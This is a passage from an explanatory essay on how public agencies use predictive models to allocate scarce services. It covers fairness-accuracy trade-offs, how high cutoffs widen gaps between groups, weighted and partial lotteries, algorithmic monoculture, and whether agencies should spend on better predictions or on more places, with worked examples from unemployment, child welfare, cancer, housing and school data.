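The first three were projects with public agencies, and the fourth was a hypothetical programme built on public data. Before the correction, recall was higher in the better-served group than in the other group, by between 50% (Kansas) and 250% (El Salvador). The researchers set the cutoffs on one set of past records and tested them on a later set, since an agency would also have to set its cutoffs using earlier records. Recall became much more equal in all four tasks, and average precision changed by less than one percentage point.

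The researchers suggest that the adjustment reduced accuracy only slightly because places were scarce. With few places, the cutoff score is high, and many people on either side of it are in need. Moving one place between groups then changes recall a lot, so a few moves can close the gap. A programme with more places would have to select people with lower scores and might lose more accuracy. The loss could also be larger if the inputs predicted need much less well in one group. The researchers present both explanations as hypotheses.

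The third result concerns property taxes rather than services. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied how US counties estimate home values for tax, using 26 million sales between 2018 and 2023. Assessors usually know less about a home than its buyer does, so their estimates tend to be too close to the local average. Suppose a county values a $100,000 home at $150,000 and a $300,000 home at $250,000. The owner of the cheaper home pays 50% too much, and the other owner about 17% too little. If better data brought the estimates to $120,000 and $280,000, both errors would shrink and the tax would be fairer.

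Smith and colleagues added public census data on neighbourhoods, excluding race, to models based on existing assessments in 1,619 counties. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 238 counties. In the other 1,381, the census data made no clear difference to the two together. Both measures improved in 229 of the 238 counties (96%), while the remaining nine had a trade-off. In a separate simulation, giving a very simple model more facts about each home improved both measures in 907 of the 908 counties with significant changes.

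Making property tax assessments more accurate doesn't always make them fairer. Smith and colleagues give the example of appeals, which mostly correct assessments that are too high. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Such appeals can make assessments more accurate overall while shifting the tax burden onto cheaper homes.

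The three results are compatible. The property tax models had much room to improve, and their unfairness came from missing information, so new data reduced both the errors and the unfairness. Fairness there meant vertical equity, which a perfectly accurate assessment satisfies. Equal false positive rates are harder to reach in Flanders because the base rates differ, and better predictions can widen the ratio between the groups' false positive rates. Rodolfa and colleagues chose equal recall, which needed only modest changes near the cutoff. An agency that required statistical parity from the same models could well have lost more accuracy, as in the worked example.

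### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Economists describe these possibilities by plotting every model an agency could build according to its error in group A and its error in group B. A model is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other model does at least as well on both errors and on the gap between them, and better on at least one of the three. An agency can make a model below the frontier fairer without giving up accuracy, until it reaches the frontier and improving one of the three measures makes at least one other worse. Auerbach and colleagues tested whether an algorithm fairer and more accurate than the hospital's cost score exists, and found that one does, which in effect means the score was below the frontier.

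When the fairest model lies between the best model for each group, an agency can reach every point on the frontier by choosing a weight λ between 0 and 1 and minimising

λ × error in A + (1 − λ) × error in B

If 90% of people belong to group A, maximising overall accuracy means giving that group's accuracy a weight of λ = 0.9. Setting λ = 0.5 would count the two groups equally, however small one of them is. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue more generally that choosing to maximise accuracy is already a judgement about whose outcomes count, because accuracy gives every correct prediction the same value.

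An agency has to estimate the fairness-accuracy frontier from a limited number of records. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) studied how this affects two groups that share one linear model. The estimated model always has a somewhat higher weighted error than the target model. But the increase can fall mostly on one group, and the other group's error may even decrease. An agency that aims to weight the groups equally can therefore end up with a model that unintentionally favours one of them.

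Fallah and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the estimates can be from the true values. The limit holds along the whole frontier at once and has a term for each group that is proportional to one over the square root of its sample size. With 10,000 records for group A and 100 for group B, those square-root factors are 0.01 and 0.1, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from group B. Another 300 records would halve group B's term but hardly change group A's.

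An agency that knows how traits are distributed in each group should collect more data from groups that carry more weight and whose outcomes are noisier. If it doesn't know this, and the same traits predict need very differently in the two groups, it should collect a similar number of samples from each. These results assume a single model for everybody, so they apply most directly where the law or the agency rules out treating groups separately.

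### Limits in use and in law

A correction that works on past records can weaken later. In Kansas, Hispanic people made up about 11% of the population studied, and after correction their recall varied more from period to period than Black people's did. It varied most when Rodolfa and colleagues chose a different model for each group. They suspect that small numbers made a model look better for Hispanic people than it was, so the method reserved too few places for them. People may also turn down an offer. If half of group B's 110 selected jobseekers declined and everyone selected in group A accepted, recall that was equal at selection would become roughly 55% for group A and 27.5% for group B.

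In the worked example, equalizing recall gives places to 16 more people in need in group B and 20 fewer in group A. It can also leave other gaps open or widen them. If most of the extra places in group B go to men, correcting for ethnicity widens the gap between men and women. An agency should therefore also check the groups it did not adjust for.

The law may rule out the most direct methods. Banks and colleagues explain that the US Supreme Court increasingly reads the Constitution as requiring government to be colour-blind. An official who picks a model because it narrows a racial gap is considering race, so the Court's approach puts that choice at risk, even though a model can disadvantage Black applicants through proxies without any official considering race. In December 2025 the Justice Department also withdrew the part of its rules for federally funded programmes that covered policies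 with unequal effects.

*Race-Aware Algorithms* takes a narrower view of what is forbidden, arguing that an organisation doesn't discriminate when it removes an unnecessary barrier that harms a disadvantaged group, because it isn't preferring one person over another by race. By that reasoning, a hospital could switch its model from predicting cost to predicting illness, but separate cutoffs by race would be much harder to defend.

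European Union law allows some preferential treatment but limits quotas. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) describes two rulings on appointments. In *Kalanke*, the EU's top court rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women. In *Marschall*, it accepted a preference that a man's individual circumstances could override. Separate cutoffs for different groups, if applied automatically, seem closer to the preference rejected in *Kalanke*. It is also unclear whether a court would consider candidates with scores of 0.90 and 0.92 equally qualified.

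Weerts and colleagues argue that courts often shouldn't treat fairness corrections as preferential treatment. If the data understate one group's merits, or the model predicts less accurately for that group, correcting the error only prevents discrimination. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights similarly said that a dating app would not be giving preferential treatment if it recommended dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others, and that the company was obliged to act. The argument is strongest when an agency can show that its scores understate need, and weaker when the scores are accurate and the agency just wants to distribute places differently.

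Agencies can sometimes avoid the legal problem by defining groups differently. In three of their four corrections, Rodolfa and colleagues used neighbourhood income, pupils' age for their grade or school poverty. The property tax reform needs no group cutoffs.

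## How ranking under scarcity widens gaps between groups

The size of the gap between groups depends partly on how few people the programme can serve. When places are very scarce, only people with the highest scores get one, and a group with a slightly higher average score can have a much larger share of its members among them. Separate cutoffs and reserved places correct the gap after a model has produced it.

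### Why a high cutoff magnifies a small difference

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, describe this effect with a formula. Each person has a true level of risk, Z. In both groups Z follows a bell-shaped normal distribution with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The average is μ_A in group A and μ_B in group B, and the gap between them is Δ = μ_A − μ_B. The agency can't observe Z and uses a score instead:

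Y = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) ε

Here ε is random noise, and ρ measures how closely the score follows the risk, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). The agency selects everyone whose score is above a cutoff t.

In their simulations the averages were 0.8 and 0.3, a gap of half a standard deviation. The formula then gives these selection rates:

| Cutoff t | Accuracy ρ | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio | Difference |
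|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 42.1% | 24.2% | 1.7 | 17.9 points |
| 1 | 0.4 | 24.8% | 18.9% | 1.3 | 5.9 points |
| 2.5 | 1 | 4.5% | 1.4% | 3.2 | 3.1 points |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.7 | 0.6 points |

The reason is the shape of the normal curve. Far above a group's average, the share of people beyond a distance x is roughly proportional to exp(−x²/2)/x, and for each group x is t − ρμ. When one group's share is divided by the other's, the t² terms cancel. What remains is exp(tρΔ), multiplied by factors that settle down as t grows. If D is the ratio of selection rates, then for high cutoffs

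ln D ≈ tρΔ + a term that stops growing with t

Because t and ρ are multiplied together, improving accuracy widens the ratio more when places are scarce. Moon and colleagues call this the Accuracy Trap.

They describe the growth as exponential, which is true as the cutoff rises but could mislead an official who thinks in terms of the number of places. With ρ = 1 and a cutoff of 2.5, the agency serves 2.9% of people. If it loses half its places, the cutoff rises only to about 2.8 and the ratio to 3.7. Halving the places again raises the ratio to about 4.1.

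The basic effect was already known from research on hiring. *Decision Aids for Addressing the Validity-Adverse Impact Trade-Off* recounts that psychologists in that field published tables in 1994 and 2001 relating the gap between two groups' average scores to their selection rates. Moon and colleagues add the role of accuracy and apply the result to public services.

### Child welfare in Toronto and breast cancer in the United States

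Moon and colleagues tested the formula on two sets of records. The first came from a child welfare agency in Toronto and contained 37,201 case notes on 583 families. A language model judged whether each note recorded progress towards the family's goals, and a family's risk score was the share of their notes that didn't. Families served by the agency's inner-city teams had an average score of 0.443, compared with 0.385 for those served by its outer teams.

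The second set covered 135,482 Black and white breast cancer patients in the United States. The researchers trained a model to predict who would die of the disease within five years, without using race as an input. In both cases, they then worked out who would be selected if an agency chose the people with the highest scores.

| Share of people selected | Inner and outer Toronto | Ratio | Black and white patients | Ratio |
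|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 78.3% and 73.5% | 1.1 | 83.1% and 73.9% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 32.6% and 21.5% | 1.5 | 37.3% and 23.3% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 9.1% and 3.2% | 2.8 | 8.8% and 4.5% | 2.0 |

The ratios rise with scarcity, as the formula predicts. The last Toronto figure is shaky, though, because 5% of 583 families is only 29.

The evidence about accuracy is weaker. Moon and colleagues added random noise to one set of scores rather than comparing better and worse models. The ratios shrank, which was bound to happen because noise that falls equally on both groups dilutes any difference between them. In practice, a model usually becomes more accurate by gaining information, and the new information may narrow or widen the gap between groups.

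Real errors are also seldom spread evenly across groups. Suppose the score is perfectly accurate for group A, but ρ is 0.4 for group B because the agency has little data on its members. At a cutoff of 2.5, the ratio is 5.1 instead of 3.2. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that lower accuracy for the lower-scoring group would make the disparity worse. Their description of imprecision as an accidental "equity buffer" therefore holds only for some kinds of imprecision, such as errors that affect both groups equally.

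### Whether the gap is real need

With ρ = 1, the score is the true risk, so the people selected are exactly those at highest risk. A ratio of 3.2 then means people at that level of risk are 3.2 times as common in group A. Suppose each group has 10,000 members and the agency has 585 places, one for each person whose true risk is above 2.5. With a less accurate score (ρ = 0.4), the agency has to lower its cutoff to about 2.1 to fill the same places.

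| | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Places for group A | 446 | 358 |
| Places for group B | 139 | 227 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Highest-risk people reached in group A | 446 of 446 | 67 of 446 |
| Highest-risk people reached in group B | 139 of 139 | 20 of 139 |

The noisy score gives group B 88 more places and halves the ratio, but it identifies only 20 of the 139 people in group B who most need help. If the gap reflects a real difference in need, the noisy score seems to help only the people at lower risk who happen to get a place.

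The cancer records allow a rough check, because they show who died. Breast cancer killed 10.7% of the Black patients within five years and 5.5% of the white patients, a ratio of just under 2. When the model selects 5% of patients, Black patients are also about twice as likely to be chosen. If selection brings earlier treatment, this looks like help reaching the group that needs it more. (The researchers had to drop about three-quarters of patients because their records were incomplete, so the figures may not hold for everyone.)

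The same ratio would be unjust if the score were wrong about need. Suppose the two groups have identical risks, but the score overstates group A's by half a standard deviation, much as the hospital's cost score overstated white patients' needs relative to Black patients'. Selection rates at the high cutoff would again be 4.5% and 1.4%, but the score's error would cause the entire difference. Removing random noise from such a score would make this disparity worse.

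It also matters whether people want to be selected. Moon and colleagues say their result applies to burdens as well as benefits, and when selection means an investigation, the higher-scoring group suffers. Toronto is hard to classify because the researchers meant the scores to direct staff time and support to struggling families, but a family may experience more attention from a child welfare agency as surveillance. The scores also depend on what caseworkers wrote. If inner-city teams record setbacks more diligently, their families will look riskier than they are. Experts checked a sample of the language model's labels, but this couldn't show whether the notes were even-handed.

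Moon and colleagues conclude that removing bias from the data can't stop ranking under scarcity from widening gaps between groups, because the ranking will still magnify any gap that remains. This is mathematically correct. But if the remaining gap reflects a real difference in need and the service is a benefit, the widening may not be a problem. The shortage itself still is, and they also suggest expanding supply.

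### Ratios and absolute differences

Whether scarcity widens a gap depends on the measure. In the first table, with ρ = 1, moving the cutoff from 1 to 2.5 raises the ratio of group A's selection rate to group B's from 1.7 to 3.2, but shrinks the difference between those rates from 17.9 percentage points to 3.1. The ratio of group B's refusal rate to group A's also falls, from 1.3 to 1.03.

Moon and colleagues prefer the ratio of selection rates to the difference between them. They argue that when a programme can serve almost nobody, every difference is small in percentage points, however unevenly the agency distributes the places. A rise in the ratio from 2 to 10 can mean a service has gone from partly open to effectively closed for one group. Moon and Guha make a similar argument about people waiting for housing, who may judge their chances against other people's.

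Health researchers have argued about this for years. *Race and Mortality Revisited* points out that lowering the pass mark of a test changes both the ratios and the differences between groups' results, even though the test-takers are the same. In its example, the difference between two groups' pass rates falls from 17 points to 8. The paper argues that a useful measure of inequality should not change when only the pass mark does. In the formula above, only Δ stays constant.

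*Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* is less strict. It compared maternal and child health across countries and found that relative and absolute measures both tend to change with how common an outcome is, though neither is fully determined by it. Either measure can therefore be informative if readers also know the overall level of the outcome. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* adds that analysts should consistently count either people with the outcome or people without it.

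Ratios can also change sharply when almost no one in one group receives the service. In an example from Moon and Guha, 40% of one group and 1% of another receive a service. A slightly larger budget adds one percentage point to each. The difference stays at 39 points, but the ratio falls from 40 to about 20.

Moon and colleagues want agencies to report how the ratio of selection rates would change across a range of budgets and levels of accuracy. This would take little work, and officials could use it to anticipate the effects of a budget cut. But the ratio doesn't show whether people in need were reached, so agencies should also publish recall for each group wherever they can measure it.

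### Strict ranking and reserved shares

Moon and Guha compare two ways of rationing places among categories of people, such as high and low priority. Under strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the top category before it moves to the next. Under reserved shares, each category gets a fixed part of the budget. If category i has n_i people and a share s_i of B places, each member's chance is

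P_i = s_i × B / n_i, up to a maximum of 1

An agency has 50 places for 1,000 people, of whom 100 are urgent cases. Group A has 400 members, 70 of them urgent, and group B has 600, 30 of them urgent. The agency chooses by lot within each category of urgency.

| | Strict ranking | 70% of places for urgent cases, 30% for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for an urgent case | 50% | 35% |
| Chance for anyone else | 0% | 1.7% |
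| Places for groups A and B | 35 and 15 | 30 and 20 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 3.5 | 2.25 |

Reserving a share of places narrows the ratio between groups and gives everyone some chance. But it also takes 15 of the 50 places from urgent cases, half of whom would go without a place even under strict ranking.

Moon and Guha give an example using shelter data from a large North American city in October 2024. They assume housing is available for 5% of the shelter population, or 468 people, and families are housed before single adults. Refugee claimants are more often in families, so 5.5% of them get housing, compared with 4.4% of everyone else. Their chances are 26% higher, although refugee status isn't part of the rule. Reserving 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults reduces the difference to 13%.

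The gap between refugees and others is modest here, and reassigning about 25 of the 468 places would close it. Strict ranking affects single adults much more, because none of them gets housing until every family has it. Whether that is fair depends on how much worse homelessness is for a family than for a single adult, which neither measure of disparity captures. Moon and Guha chose the 70% and 30% shares arbitrarily, and an agency would have to justify the shares it chose.

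### The case for weighted lotteries

An agency could also let chance decide some cases. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) bases its argument on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim. A person has a claim to something if fairness is a reason to give it to them. When two people have equal claims to one kidney, Broome thinks they should have equal chances of getting it. If one claim is only slightly weaker, he finds it implausible that the person who holds it should have no chance.

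This leads to a weighted lottery. The agency draws one person at a time, and in each draw a person's chance is the strength of their claim divided by the total strength of the claims of everyone still waiting. A stronger claim improves a person's odds without excluding people whose claims are weaker.

Jain and colleagues also argue that nobody knows the true strength of a claim, and that a strict cutoff ignores this uncertainty. Predictions rest on limited data, and a model trained on a slightly different sample may rank people differently.

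The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery will sometimes favour a very weak claim over a very strong one. Jain and colleagues give the example of two patients who need a kidney, one with a 99% chance of surviving with the transplant and the other with a 1% chance. It would be very unfair if the second patient won. They therefore also propose a partial lottery, which gives some places outright to people with the strongest claims and draws lots only among those near the cutoff.

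Researchers tested a partial lottery on Swiss unemployment records from 2003, with places for a quarter of jobseekers. Under a strict cutoff, about 63% of those selected stayed out of work for at least a year. The researchers then gave half the places to people with the highest scores and filled the rest by lottery from people on either side of the cutoff. The share who stayed out of work that long fell by just 0.8 percentage points, or eight people in every 1,000 places, because the model could barely distinguish between the people in the lottery.

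The researchers also tried using disagreement between models to decide who enters the lottery. They retrained a model 11 times on random halves of the data, gave places to everyone selected by all 11 versions, and weighted everyone else's chances by how many versions selected them. For one type of model, this method lost 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for an equally large lottery around the cutoff.

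### What a lottery costs people in need

In the earlier example of 1,000 jobseekers and 300 training places, the size of the lottery strongly affects who gets a place. The predicted risks add up to 300, so a weighted lottery can give each person a chance equal to their risk. In the partial lottery, everyone with a 60% risk gets a place, and people with risks of 50% and 40% draw lots for the other 110.

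| | Strict cutoff | Partial lottery | Weighted lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places for groups A and B | 230 and 70 | 220 and 80 | 200 and 100 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Recall in groups A and B | 65% and 39% | 61% and 41% | 47% and 35% |
| People in need reached | 169 | 163 | 130 |

The weighted lottery brings the selection rates closest together, but people in need in both groups do worse than under the strict cutoff. Separate cutoffs give both groups a recall of 55% and still reach 165 people. An agency that mainly wants to close a gap between groups should adjust the cutoffs, if the law allows it. The better argument for a lottery is its fairness to individuals whose claims are too similar to rank reliably.

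Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt even that argument when claims differ. They note that Broome finds weighted chances plausible but gives no real argument for them. Fairness might instead require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. Even if the ideal chances for two people were 90% and 10%, a strict ranking (100% and 0%) would come closer to them than a coin toss.

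This objection is strong when the agency knows that one family needs help much more than another, as when one is sleeping outside and the other is behind on the rent. It is much weaker for families near the cutoff of an uncertain score, where the agency doesn't know who needs help more.

### People refused everywhere

Jain and colleagues also worry about people being refused repeatedly because many organisations use similar models. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that when decision systems share components, such as a vendor's model, they will more often all refuse the same people. If their mistakes were independent, a person wrongly refused by one organisation would have another chance elsewhere. In Jain and colleagues' simulations with at least three decision-makers, a partial lottery that lowered expected precision by about 2% reduced the share of people refused by all of them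 by more than 20%.

The best evidence comes from hiring. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. Yet when the researchers ran every applicant through all of the vendor's models, each was recommended for at least one position, including those rejected from all ten.

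Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is fixed. If all employers share a ranking, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the next, and so on. The same number of people end up without a job as when each employer uses its own model, though they may be different people. Likewise, if a city has 500 subsidised flats, the number of applicants left without one is the same however many models its housing agencies use.

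But their reply assumes that each person takes only one job, whereas a person can receive several public services. Suppose 100 people are in equal need and three programmes have 25 places each. If all three use the same ranking, the same 25 people get all three services and the other 75 get none. If each programme draws lots separately, about 42 people get none. The total amount of help is the same, but it reaches more than twice as many people. This is a good reason to randomise when needs are equal, but not if the 25 people at the top really need all three services.

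### Bands, smoother odds and a lottery in practice

Moon and colleagues suggest a simple lottery for child welfare, in which the agency gives equal priority to every case above some score and chooses among them at random. Los Angeles's homelessness agency has moved partway toward this approach. It used to rank people for supportive housing by their vulnerability score, but in recent years it has instead used the score to determine eligibility, according to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025).

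Bands create new cliffs at their edges. Research funders such as the Swiss National Science Foundation already fund the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots among those in between. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found that under existing designs, changing one reviewer's score by one point could shift a proposal's chance by more than 30 percentage points. They propose odds that rise in a straight line with the score u:

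p = w × u + b, but never below 0 or above 1

The agency chooses the slope w and sets b so that the chances add up to the number of places. With two places and four candidates, the chances might be 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. A steeper slope brings the result closer to strict ranking, and a flatter one brings it closer to a lottery with equal chances. Individual fairness calls for a weighted lottery of this kind.

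*Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes a lottery that a Pennsylvania health system ran in the winter of 2021–2022 to allocate a preventive drug. The health system had 450 doses for more than 200,000 potentially eligible patients with weakened immune systems. Doctors first narrowed the pool to the 10,834 at greatest risk. State guidelines ruled out using race, so the health system gave patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods two entries instead of one.

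Those patients won 29.1% of the doses, compared with 16.6% in simulations of an unweighted lottery. Black patients' share rose from 7.1% to 9.1%. But only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug. Another 181 declined it, and 86 didn't respond to repeated calls, even though the health system had arranged free transport and plain-language explanations. Among the winners, 118 of 402 white patients received a dose, but only 3 of 41 Black patients did.

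## Better predictions or more places

Lotteries and reserved shares divide a fixed number of places. An agency with money to spend can also add places, or collect better data so that its existing places go to the people who need them most. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, by Unai Fischer-Abaigar, Christoph Kern and Juan Carlos Perdomo, offers a way to compare these two options and finds that, for most programmes, adding places does more good than an equal improvement in prediction. But "equal" is hard to define because places and accuracy come in different units, and the better choice also depends on costs and on what the agency counts as success.

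### The share of the worst-off that a programme finds

Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off fraction β of a population and screens the fraction α predicted to be worst off. The system's value, V, is its recall, meaning the share of the worst-off group that is screened. V includes no penalty for screening people who do not need help, so it suits offers of support better than fraud checks.

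To calculate V, the three researchers assume that outcomes and prediction errors both follow normal curves, and that the errors are unrelated to the predictions. A single number, R², then captures how good the predictions are. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). The correlation between predictions and outcomes is ρ = √R², and

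V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β

Φ⁻¹(α) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share α of people below it, and Φ⁻¹(β) is the corresponding point for β. Φ₂ is the probability that a person falls below both points, meaning that she is among the worst-off and the agency screens her. Dividing by β gives the share of the worst-off whom the agency screens.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 jobseekers, the 200 with the worst prospects count as in need, and an agency has 200 places (α = β = 0.2). The agency's model has an R² of 0.25.

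| | Places | People in need found, out of 200 | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 200 | 87 | 44% |
| Ten more points of capacity | 300 | 115 | 58% |
| Ten more points of R² | 200 | 98 | 49% |

The prediction-access ratio is the gain from extra capacity divided by the gain from an equal increase in R²:

PAR = [V(α + Δ, β, R²) − V(α, β, R²)] / [V(α, β, R² + Δ) − V(α, β, R²)]

Here it is about 2.5, because the extra places find 28 more people in need and the better model finds 11. The agency should add places if

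cost of the extra capacity / cost of the extra accuracy < PAR

and otherwise improve its predictions. If a place costs €1,000, the 100 extra places cost €100,000, and ten points of R² are the better buy only if the agency can get them for less than about €40,000.

To use the ratio, someone still has to estimate the costs, which is the hard part. Of the 100 extra places, 72 go to people who are not in need, which may be fine for a short interview but is wasteful for a year of training. An agency also pays for places every year, while a new data link might serve it for a decade. The paper leaves such differences between fixed and recurring costs to later work. An agency may also be unable to raise R² by ten points, however much it spends, because people's lives are hard to predict.

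### Where better prediction pays most

The paper proves that small improvements in prediction have the largest effect when R² is close to 0 or close to 1. The jobseeker example, still with 200 places, shows how large the difference is:

| R² rises from | V rises from |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 20% to 24% |
| 0.25 to 0.26 | 43.6% to 44.1% |
| 0.99 to 1 | 94% to 100% |

A small gain in R² improves the ranking most when R² is near zero, because the ranking depends on the correlation, which is the square root of R². Raising R² from 0 to 0.01 raises the correlation from 0 to 0.1, while raising R² from 0.25 to 0.26 raises the correlation only from 0.50 to 0.51.

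When predictions are already nearly perfect, the remaining mistakes all concern people close to the cutoff. The typical error is √(1 − R²) times the spread of outcomes, so even at an R² of 0.99 it is a tenth of the spread, enough to put a fair number of these people on the wrong side. Removing this error helps much only if the number of places matches the number of people in need. With far fewer places, nearly everyone the agency screens is already in need, and with far more, the agency already screens nearly everyone in need. The researchers call prediction a "first and last-mile effort".

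Most programmes lie in between. In the model, a small increase in capacity does at least as much as an equal increase in R² if three conditions hold: R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the worst-off make up 3–50% of the population, and there are no more places than people in need.

The advantage of adding places over improving predictions becomes much larger when places are very scarce. With only 20 places for the same 1,000 jobseekers, the model finds about 13 of the 200 people in need. A perfect model would find 20, so better predictions could add only about seven people. Another 100 places, filled using the existing model, would add about 46. The paper's lower bound on the ratio grows roughly as α to the power −1/(1 − R²). For an R² of 0.25, the bound multiplies by about 2.5 each time a very small capacity halves.

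### German jobseekers

Real outcomes don't follow a normal curve, so the researchers repeated the exercise on German administrative records of 553,980 unemployment spells that began between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model on spells from 2010 and 2011 to predict how long a person would stay out of work, then tested it on spells from 2015. Its R² was 0.15, which is typical for predictions of this kind.

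The model found 28% of the long-term unemployed when the agency could screen a tenth of jobseekers, and 56% when it could screen a quarter. To find 75%, the agency would need to screen a share of jobseekers about 25 percentage points larger than the share at risk. If 15% were at risk, it would have to screen about 40%, and only around 28% of those screened would be long-term cases. The 25-point gap stayed about the same when the researchers used other cutoffs for long-term unemployment.

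They then compared ten more points of capacity with ten more points of R². To simulate a better model, they shrank every prediction error by the same proportion, about 6%. The ratio was above one at the capacities where most programmes operate, as in the theory. When the starting point was random selection, the ratio fell below one once the agency could screen at least a tenth of jobseekers, so an agency with no model has good reason to build one.

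The model need not be complicated. The researchers also tried a four-level decision tree, which sorts people by at most four yes-or-no questions and fits on one sheet of paper. It lowered V by only 1–8%, depending on capacity. An agency could make up the loss with a few extra places, and caseworkers could see why the tree put a jobseeker in a given group.

### How the measure of success changes the advice

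In their 2026 follow-up, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated different programme designs directly on real records instead of using normal curves. One of their cases is a cash programme in Ethiopia that uses a proxy means test to select households. The data come from a 2015 survey that recorded what 4,694 households consumed and the traits such tests use.

In this setting, better prediction mostly means surveying more households. A survey costs about $13 per household, adjusted for local prices, and the simulated transfer is $100, so $1,000 pays for either ten transfers or about 77 surveys. Many countries have surveyed few of their households. The median registry in low- and middle-income countries covers 21% of households, and coverage ranges from under 1% in Belize to over 99% in Argentina. In the simulation, the programme has no data on unsurveyed households and treats them all as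 average.

The researchers first counted how many households below the poverty line, about a third of all households, received a transfer. A small increase in capacity raised this number far more than an equal increase in survey coverage, but cost about eight times as much. For a typical programme, which they assumed had 20% survey coverage and enough money to pay 5% of households, extra money spent on either would reach about as many poor households. Such a programme was already dividing its budget well, and with more money it should expand both together.

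Counting households ignores how poor each one is. The second measure, a standard one in development economics, gives more weight to help for the poorest. With the settings in the study, a transfer of b to a household that consumes w a year is worth

½ × [1/w² − 1/(w + b)²]

By this formula, $100 is worth seven times as much to a household that consumes $500 a year as to one that consumes $1,000. The first measure counts the two households equally if both are below the poverty line.

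This change reversed the advice, although the households, the model and the prices stayed the same. Over much of the range, surveying more households now did more good than paying more of them. The typical programme should move money from transfers to surveys, and a new one should spend much of its early budget on data.

The World Bank's *Fit for purpose social protection targeting key to supporting those in need* (2022) matches the second measure better. It reports that concentrating benefits on the poorest is often more equitable and cost-effective than expanding coverage. That may well be true, but an official who reports only how many poor households were reached will see little of this advantage, and may cut the survey budget for reasons that seem sound.

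The advice became even more complicated when the researchers let the size of the transfer vary. With survey coverage fixed at 20%, the best design was larger payments to fewer households until the budget reached a certain size, when it switched abruptly to smaller payments to many. When they let survey coverage vary too, the abrupt switch disappeared. I doubt many ministries could act on advice this sensitive to circumstances without doing the calculations for their own country, as Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues recommend and provide software to do.

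In their German case, they used a newer sample of labour market records to examine which data are worth having. They sorted the information into five groups, such as demographic traits, the last job and earlier dealings with the employment agency. A person's history with the agency supplied most of the gain, and the other groups added little. If linking each new group of data cost as much as five points of capacity, the agency should get the most informative data first and then spend on places. A rule based on past unemployment might therefore be enough, although it would have little information about recent migrants and others with no history at the agency.

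### Choosing schools and neighbourhoods instead of people

An agency can also spend less on prediction by selecting whole schools or neighbourhoods instead of individuals. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied a system that Wisconsin launched in 2012 to warn schools about pupils who might drop out. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil and labelled about 11% of pupils high risk.

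The system ranked pupils well. About 97% of those it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those it labelled high risk. It is much less clear that the warnings helped anyone. The researchers compared pupils whose scores were just above or just below the line between moderate and high risk, who should otherwise have been alike. A high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the true effect could be zero. V measures how many people a system finds, which is useful only if those people then get help.

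Perdomo and colleagues then trained two new models. One used everything, and the other used only facts about the school and district, such as its budget, average test scores and local incomes. They compared the 11% of pupils whom each model ranked as most at risk:

| | All data | School and district data only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Male | nearly 63% | 52.5% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |

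They argue that the simpler model is just as good for targeting. If extra help raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for any pupil who isn't already almost certain to graduate, it helps both groups equally.

However, the simpler model is worse when measured by V. About 10% of Wisconsin pupils don't graduate on time, so the full model finds roughly 43% of them and the simpler one 35%. As in Ethiopia, which option is better depends on the measure. The argument for equal benefit is plausible, but it rests on an effect that the study could not distinguish from zero and could estimate only near the cutoff.

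Choosing by school also misses struggling pupils in good districts. About 10% of pupils in the test data had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model but were not flagged by the simpler one. However, five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of its dropouts, and funding targeted at schools can pay for things that individual scores cannot direct, such as smaller classes. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the warning scores in October 2023 while it looked into tools that would better meet schools' needs.

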